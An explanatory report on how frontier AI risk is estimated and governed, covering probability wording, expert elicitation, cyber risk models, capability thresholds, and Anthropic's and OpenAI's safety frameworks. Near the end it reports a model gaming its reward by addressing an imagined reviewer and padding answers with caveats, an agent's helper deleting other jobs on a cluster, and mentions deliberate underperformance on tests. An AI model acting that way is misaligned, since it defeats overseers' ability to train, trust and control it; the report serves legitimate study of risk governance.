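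The meaning of "very low" also depends on the harm. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 is very low for a burglary, but for a death it is ten times the level that the British nuclear regulator calls unacceptable.

### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines the phrases it uses for likelihood as ranges of probability. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. It states confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees.

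A coin toss shows why the two scales differ. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen 5,000 heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%, and so should someone who knows that a coin is bent but not which way. The likelihood is the same, but ten heads in a row would hardly change the first person's estimate and would change the second's a lot.

Fixed definitions do not guarantee that readers use them. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report. The volunteers understood the probability phrases as less extreme than the panel intended, even when they had its definitions to hand. A later study in 24 countries found the same tendency, but readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase. AI developers could easily add such ranges to their next reports.

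### Anthropic's new ratings in August 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, so "very low" covered more than one level of risk. In August it raised the rating to "low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that it had chosen the higher one because its overall uncertainty had grown.

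The Next Web concludes that the change reflected uncertainty and not new evidence, but the two are hard to separate. The incidents were evidence about how well Anthropic understands its models. And when an estimate is close to zero, extra uncertainty tends to raise it, because there is far more room for error above it than below. Suppose that Anthropic's staff were 90% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 0.1%, and allowed a 10% chance that it was 2%. Their overall estimate would be

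(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 2%) = 0.29%

If the incidents lowered their trust in the first figure from 90% to 70%, the estimate would more than double, to 0.67%, even though they had learned nothing about any particular route to catastrophe.

A reader who saw only the two ratings could not tell whether the models had become more dangerous, the evidence had become weaker, or the company had moved the line between "very low" and "low". thezvi points out that these terms seem to have no strict definition, so readers cannot rule out a moved line. He also argues that Anthropic's own reasoning did not permit "very low", because Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately built-in misalignment as low, and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He notes that elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic reclassified a February rating from "very low" to "low" in hindsight. A plot of the ratings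 as first published would therefore show a rise in risk that Anthropic no longer believed had happened.

Readers can still infer that Anthropic has become less willing to vouch for its models, but not by how much. Under the IPCC's approach, Anthropic could have kept "very low" and lowered its stated confidence from high to medium, and readers would have seen that only the confidence had changed.

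Anthropic's statement on automated research came closer to that pattern, explaining what had changed and why. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company as less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic had to rely on broader judgements instead, including one reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

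Anthropic may have been too confident even before its tests saturated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research.

### Asking experts for numbers

When there are too few records to estimate a probability, analysts can ask experts for an estimate. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this. In its most common form, the Delphi study, experts make their estimates separately, learn what the others think and then estimate again.

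*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated the narrower risk of epidemics started by lone attackers, using a simple model based on past cases and expert judgement. It put the yearly chance at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and to plan an attack.

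Both estimates rise five- to sevenfold. This agreement is some reassurance that neither is absurd, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the people making such estimates share the same gaps in knowledge. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) observes that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident data, while experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have not happened.

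A median reported alone can also hide how much people disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI models that answered the same question clustered around 10%, and their spread was about a fifth of the researchers'. The models may agree more closely because they were trained on much the same text, not because their estimates are better informed.

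One remedy is to ask each expert for more than a single figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, asked 272 experts in 37 countries to spread their probability across levels of severity for each type of harm. An expert could then say that a harm would probably be minor but had a small chance of being catastrophic.

### A risk model of cybercrime

A quantitative risk model divides the route to a harm into steps and estimates each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models of AI-assisted attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that they began with cyberattacks because AI is already increasing that risk and the field lends itself to numbers.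 Every model has the same form:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An intruder has to complete several stages, including getting into the network, gaining wider access and avoiding detection. The researchers calculated the overall chance of success by multiplying together the chances of completing each stage, given success at the one before.

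The researchers first estimated every factor for criminals without AI. Then they asked how the factors would change if the criminals had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty, drawn from two benchmarks. Human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The researchers invited 43 specialists and nine accepted. For each factor and each level of difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. With ten factors and five levels, each expert gave about 50 sets of figures. The experts discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and then estimated again.

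The researchers combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range the expert considered plausible, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. This produced a distribution of possible damage instead of a single figure. Using the same expert for every factor matters because someone who expects more attackers may also expect more damage per attack, and mixing the experts' answers would hide that link.

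Nine experts spent weeks on one scenario, ransomware, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts for the other eight scenarios. They also ran the model on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the humans. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large using the humans' estimates as using the model's.

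The human experts also disagreed with one another, mostly about quantities, and they disagreed more on harder tasks. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to state a wide range. Murray and colleagues found that the correlation between the two varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so a wide range was not a consistent sign of an unusual opinion. One participant gave a value that was a third of the starting figure for criminals without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure.

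Access to the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the decreases. The experts, who were simulated by an AI model, predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the starting estimates. This cut out the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average, so part of the decrease came from how the AI model expresses uncertainty rather than from an expected effect on crime.

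Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but they think the results can help to rank risks and show whether those risks are rising or falling. Their models leave out how defenders would respond, and they say that wholly new kinds of attack would need a different method.

### Multiplying three rough estimates

Suppose a developer wants to know the yearly chance that criminals will use its model in a major attack. It puts the chance that a capable group tries at 0.1 to 0.5, the chance that the group gets past the safeguards at 0.05 to 0.3, and the chance that the attack then succeeds at 0.1 to 0.5. None of these ranges looks unreasonable. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives

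0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005
0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075

The answer lies somewhere between once in 2,000 years and once in 13, a 150-fold range.

The extremes require all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, 90% of results lie between about 0.0015 and 0.025, a 16-fold range. But Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten factors has 45. Here, a group skilled enough to beat the safeguards is probably also better at carrying out the attack.

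Even the 150-fold range is narrow enough to settle some decisions. If the developer's risk tolerance is one attack in 10,000 years, the whole range is above it, so the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back without waiting for better estimates. If the tolerance is one attack in 100 years, it falls inside the range. Another safeguard that stops nine in ten of the remaining attempts would lower the top of the range to 0.0075 attacks a year, which is below the tolerance, as long as the trick that beats the existing safeguards does not also beat the new one.

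The developer can also compare costs without knowing the true risk. If a successful attack would do £1 billion of damage, a measure that halves the risk saves between £250,000 and £37.5 million a year on average. If the measure costs £200,000 a year, it is worth buying even at the lowest estimate of the risk.

The ranges also show where research would help most. The safeguards estimate has the widest of the three ranges, a factor of six. If testing narrowed it to a factor of two, the overall range would shrink from 150-fold to 50-fold.

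### False precision and words nobody can check

Critics rightly say that such numbers make guesses look like measurements. A yearly risk of 0.15% sounds like a figure from an insurer's table, and people are likely to repeat it more often than the assumptions behind it. Publishing ranges reduces the problem, although many readers will remember only the middle of the range.

Verbal risk ratings avoid false precision by committing the developer to very little. If a developer rates the risk of a catastrophe "very low", the rating looks right when none follows, and the developer can still say that "very low" never meant zero when one does. Numerical forecasts can be checked over many cases, because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

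Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial in which people did laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The median virologist predicted a success rate of 30% with the internet alone and 40% with AI as well. Superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record of prediction, predicted 8% and 16%. They were much closer to the actual results, though they also overestimated the effect of AI. The groups were small, but the superforecasters remained more accurate in further analysis. The virologists' error could be measured because they gave numbers, which would not have been possible if they had predicted only a "moderate" benefit.

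A forecast of a catastrophe cannot be scored in the same way, because that would require waiting for many catastrophes to happen. The best available evidence of its reliability is the forecaster's record on smaller events, but that record may not indicate how well they predict catastrophes.

Numbers also make disagreements easier to locate, which is Murray and colleagues' main argument for using them. Two analysts who both call a risk low may differ a hundredfold in their estimates without knowing it. If they publish the factors behind their estimates, they may find that they disagree only about the damage per attack. Jackson and colleagues add that building a risk model exposes assumptions and missing evidence before anyone assigns a number.

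On balance, the case for expressing uncertainty in numbers rather than words is stronger, at least for harms that people can describe. Giving an honest range greatly reduces false precision, whereas a word too vague to check can only be fixed by defining it with a number.

### Harms that resist probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, in which people can list what might happen but cannot say how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that frontier AI presents a harder problem, because nobody can complete the list. Probability theory assigns numbers to a defined set of events. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what it is and how doctors detect it, and lacks only the rate at which the drug causes it. An analyst worried about an AI-designed weapon may not know what the weapon would be.

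They propose pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters, who price possible losses. The writers describe a catastrophe in detail, including its causes and what might have limited it. The underwriters estimate its probability and cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the cycle repeats with new scenarios.

American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. This detail lets an insurer work out which of its customers have buildings and employees downwind.

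Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on history leaves out the second and third groups. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group to the second, so underwriters can estimate their expected losses. Ten separate scenarios, each with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 and a cost of $50 billion, would give an expected loss of $500 million a year, compared with zero under the historical method.

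A vivid story can seem more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, although adding detail can never make a story more probable. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, so that nobody prices their own story. They also expect detail to restrain alarm, because an underwriter can ask how likely each step is. That seems plausible for trained underwriters, but the paper supports it with a mathematical model, not a trial. Underwriters who price hurricane risk can learn from a long record of claims, but they would have no such record for AI catastrophes.

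Even with careful work, the total would also be incomplete, because it leaves out harms that nobody has imagined. Each new scenario that does not overlap with the others would increase it. If the individual estimates are sound, the total is therefore a minimum, and an organisation can use it to show that the risk exceeds its tolerance but not that the risk is low enough.

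## How do developers decide when tests cannot show whether a danger threshold has been crossed?

Developers have to choose safeguards for each new model even when nobody can estimate its risk well. Most frontier developers try to settle the choice in advance with an if-then commitment, a promise to put stated safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Their commentary appeared on the blog of the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI and gives their own views.

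Such a commitment combines a threshold, a test and a set of safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The test is a set of automated evaluations, and OpenAI decides in advance what score on each one indicates that the model may have crossed the threshold. The safeguards are tighter security and, before release, protections against misuse. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers unprecedented dangers and requires safeguards even during development.

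This arrangement lets staff choose the safeguards before a product launch depends on that choice. But the commitment provides for only two outcomes, that a model has crossed the threshold or that it has not.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic explained that its models now passed most of its quick tests for biological weapons risk, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing the tests did not show that the risk was high either, because someone who knows the textbook answers can still fail in the laboratory.

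To find out more, Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, a study of people doing real laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Slow trials can show danger much more easily than safety, however well researchers run them. If a trial takes nine months and a developer releases a new model every three, the results describe a model three generations old. A large effect is still useful evidence, because a stronger model will probably help at least as much as the one tested, but a small effect is reassuring only about the model tested.

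The ambiguity also weakened Anthropic's influence on others. The company had hoped to persuade other developers and governments to act by showing them evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic could adopt safeguards on suspicion alone, but its suspicion was a weak argument for others to do the same.

### Early warnings and safety margins

When test results are uncertain, developers can act before a model reaches a capability threshold. They can set an early-warning threshold at a lower level of capability, so that safeguards are ready in time. Google DeepMind, for example, sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response.

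Anthropic introduced something similar in October 2024. Its first policy required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without help. The new version made these abilities a checkpoint, which would prompt further tests and faster preparation. The change also loosened the policy, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities, at the level it originally considered, did not call for the stronger safeguards.

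A safety margin is the gap between the point where a developer acts and the point where it expects danger. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The company tested its models at every fourfold increase. If a model fell just short of triggering a warning at one test, its effective compute would grow at most fourfold before the next, which is less than the sixfold increase at which Anthropic expected danger.

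Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024. One reason it gave was that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict how wide the margin should be, although that uncertainty is the reason for having one. Margins and early warnings also depend on ability growing fairly smoothly. If a new training method pushes a model past both the warning and the threshold between two tests, developers have no time to prepare.

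In another change in the 2024 revision, which mattered more in practice, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. A model that did not clearly fail a safety test had previously needed no new safeguards, but now it needed them unless staff could show that it was safely below the threshold.

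### Safeguards without proof of danger

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so it released the model under its stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic also tightened its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

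Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that bypassed the safeguards than through theft of the model. The argument is plausible, but the revision made the standard easier to meet just before it applied.

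OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High for biology, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Several of OpenAI's rules favour caution in such cases. The company treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. If it suspects a model of deliberately underperforming, it may use a cautious upper estimate instead. It also starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

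A case in August 2026 was harder because it involved the Critical threshold. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

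OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws, on which Astra did far better than its predecessor. Experts then had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. Less than four weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

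OpenAI could resolve its doubt quickly because testers can safely let a model break into a computer they own. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so doubts about biological risk are likely to last longer.

OpenAI's strictest rule says that if a model is Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The episode also showed that this rule does not cover a model that only might be Critical. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but continued some training under tighter controls, and it restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. Its announcements describe the new controls in detail but give no measurable Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether the company met its rule or reinterpreted it.

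OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework was still in force at the time. In May 2026, the company had published a separate document on new legal requirements but kept the framework as "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). After the doubts about Astra arose, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

Google DeepMind leaves more to its own judgement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared version 3.0 of its framework with version 2.0 and found the newer one vaguer in several places. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerously fast AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company committed in version 2.0 to updating its safety cases as it learned more, but under version 3.0 it may do so if it thinks this necessary. For misalignment,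 it calls its thresholds exploratory and sets no criteria for acceptable risk. An alert can therefore start a discussion, but the company has not committed to a particular outcome if that discussion is inconclusive.

### How sure should a developer be before acting?

Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, c the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be needless, and L the loss from leaving out safeguards that turn out to be needed. A developer that adds safeguards wastes c with probability 1 − p. One that leaves them out loses L with probability p. It should therefore add them when

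pL > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c/(c + L)

If omitting necessary safeguards would do 99 times as much harm as adding unnecessary ones, the developer should add safeguards when the probability that the model has crossed the danger threshold exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The developer does not have to show that the model is dangerous, or even that danger is likely.

Under this rule, what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 makes sense, even though neither had proof that a threshold had been crossed. But the same evidence would seldom justify much more expensive measures. Suppose the next level of safeguards costs 50 times as much and the loss stays the same. The developer should then act only when p exceeds 50/(50 + 99), or about 34%. Ambiguous test results can easily leave a reasonable person with a probability above 1%, but seldom above 34%.

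The drawbacks of safeguards can be substantial. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Safeguards also block legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems.

Applying the rule requires a value for p, which tests in the zone of ambiguity do not provide. If one team estimates p at 0.5% and another at 5%, they will reach opposite decisions under a 1% threshold, and both may be able to defend their estimates. The people who choose the estimate may also have a product launch that depends on it.

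The answer also depends on whose losses the developer counts. The developer pays for safeguards, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a biological attack. A company that counted only a tenth of the loss in the first example would wait until p reached about 9% before applying safeguards. The rule also assumes that safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevented only half of it, the threshold for p would double to about 2%.

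In practice, developers have more than two options. They can release a model to a small group, switch off its most dangerous functions or delay while they run another test. A delay is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision, so there is reason to be sceptical of further tests that are likely to be ambiguous too. The rule also gives little guidance about extinction. If the loss is treated as unlimited, the threshold falls to zero, and the developer would have to guard against every danger anyone can imagine.

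### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy was to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons. Uncertainty about whether models had crossed danger thresholds had weakened the public case for action. Governments had shifted their focus from safety to competitiveness and growth. And one company alone might find it impossible to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of model weights from Security Level 1 to 5, and considers the top level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

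Williams and Freund add that Anthropic's commitment to pause could distort the risk assessment it depended on. If declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force a pause, staff had a motive not to declare it.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
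|---|---|---|
| Help with making known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with developing new ones | Apply such protections to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near Level 4 |
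| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely |
| Automated research | Carry out ambitious security projects, monitor all critical AI development and publish the findings | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

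Alongside its periodic risk reports, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals. One goal is for its own testing to find more ways around its safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them through its bug bounty programme. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its progress on them. It hopes that wanting to avoid embarrassment will motivate staff as the old requirements did.

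By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. In April it clarified that it might still pause in circumstances the policy does not list. Other revisions changed the threshold for automated research, which shows how hard that threshold is to define. In 2025 a model would cross the first of two research thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced both with a single threshold, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, a model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

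Anthropic also decided in July that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It reasoned that the trend might then continue without accelerating. This reasoning is coherent, but it could exclude a dramatic change in how research is done. Anthropic explained each change in a public log, which helps outsiders judge whether it was improving a definition or moving a threshold that its models were approaching.

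### The charge of broken promises

Anthropic's most controversial change was dropping the pause commitment. It had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready, and some accused the company of breaking it.

Anthropic's defenders can point to an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The pause commitment was therefore always conditional. Williams and Freund accept this but think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. That criticism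 seems fair, since a company that benefits from looking firmly committed should make its exceptions as visible as its promise.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively to Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They consider three options Anthropic had when it could not meet its own requirements. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which is the option they prefer. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

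They also think the loss of the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risk is unacceptable. A pause would have been a credible warning, while a report that admits to high risk but defends the release will attract less attention. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without copying the risk reports. And if Anthropic believes that no company can solve the problem alone, then by its own reasoning it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

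The argument from impossibility is convincing for Security Level 5, but it does not explain why Anthropic made so few firm promises about things within its control. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals, and board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability, neither of which would depend on what competitors do.

### Judging risk against competitors

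Several developers reserve the right to take their competitors' behaviour into account. If criminals can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, adding safeguards to another model prevents less harm, so L in the decision rule is smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds may put careful developers at a disadvantage.

The clauses vary in strictness. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors but, according to Stelling and colleagues, specifies no method for doing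 so. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could fail to apply if a similar model exists elsewhere.

The main danger is that companies keep lowering their standards in response to one another. Even under OpenAI's conditions, a careful company can lower its standards to just above those of a careless one, and the next company can then use both as its baseline. Risks that each developer can call small also add up. If ten developers each add a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, together they create a yearly chance of about 1%.

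Anthropic now has to report the full risk from its models even when it thinks its own contribution is small. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic has also made two commitments to raise its standards based on where its competitors stand. If all its rivals at the highest level of capability can make strong safety arguments, it will delay its own models until it matches them. If it has a clear lead at that level, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds, and the second commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

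### What the frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions, with all four areas weighted equally. One researcher scored each criterion first, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and others checked the scores for consistency. Vague wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

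Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere came last at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitments in the 12 frameworks would score 54%, which means companies could close much of the shortfall without new science.

The scores measure what companies have put in writing, which may differ from what they do. xAI, for instance, released its model Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped to write G42's third-placed framework. Anthropic's score is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

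All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance that outsiders could verify. Meta did best, at 22%, because it names specific outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. Outsiders could see that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra, but had no published limit against which to judge the remaining risk.

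## How do organisations revise their safeguards as evidence comes in?

Before release, a developer has to guess how people will use a model and which safeguards will hold. Real use then produces evidence that tests could not. A developer can use this evidence by releasing the model to a few users first and widening access in stages. At each stage, it monitors what happens, investigates anything that goes wrong, changes the safeguards, and reassesses the risk before giving more people access.

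Pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed a large jump in hacking ability, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic therefore limited the model to organisations it had invited into Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. The public got Fable 5, which has the same weights but runs behind classifiers that block more requests.

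### Learning rather than repetition

An organisation can repeatedly review evidence and revise its safeguards without learning anything. If nobody wrote down what they expected, almost any result will look like confirmation. Unless staff agreed beforehand what would count as bad news, they will debate each warning while the model keeps running. Somebody also needs the power to stop or reverse the release.

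The bank that wanted an AI agent to pay small refunds might predict 5 mistaken refunds in the first 1,000, and decide that at 10 the head of complaints will switch the agent off without asking permission. If the prediction is right, chance will produce 10 or more mistakes only about 3% of the time. If the true rate is four times the predicted rate, the count will reach 10 more than 99% of the time. The bank therefore knows before it starts that this limit will rarely raise a false alarm or miss a serious problem, as long as staff can recognise a mistaken refund.

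AI developers have parts of this arrangement. OpenAI registered predictions before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, though such registration is still rare. It also has a trigger for its most serious monitoring alerts, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic changed the training tasks and resumed training from an earlier copy of the model.

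### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, as Williams and Freund note. The first appeared in February 2026. In the second, published on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed a hole in a safeguard that it had overlooked in the first.

Since May 2025, Anthropic has used classifiers to stop its more capable models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a suspicious conversation. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledges that somebody seeking a weapon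 could probably have got one of the jobs.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent through the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. This is fairly good evidence that nobody got serious help with a weapon. Its strength depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 would miss, which Anthropic could estimate by planting some among the messages it checks.

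In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" because it had not considered that the risk could arise on the contractor platforms. It has since corrected the rating to "low", and it believes the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely. That inference is sound, since a fault that lasts eleven months is evidence about how well a company notices faults. Anthropic could measure this ability by deliberately switching off a safeguard where doing so is harmless and timing how long staff take to notice.

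The August report describes another incident, which staff noticed because of the damage it caused. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of the agent's helpers deleted a large number of other jobs running there. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record that could confirm this, because it neither logged nor automatically monitored the employee's AI use.

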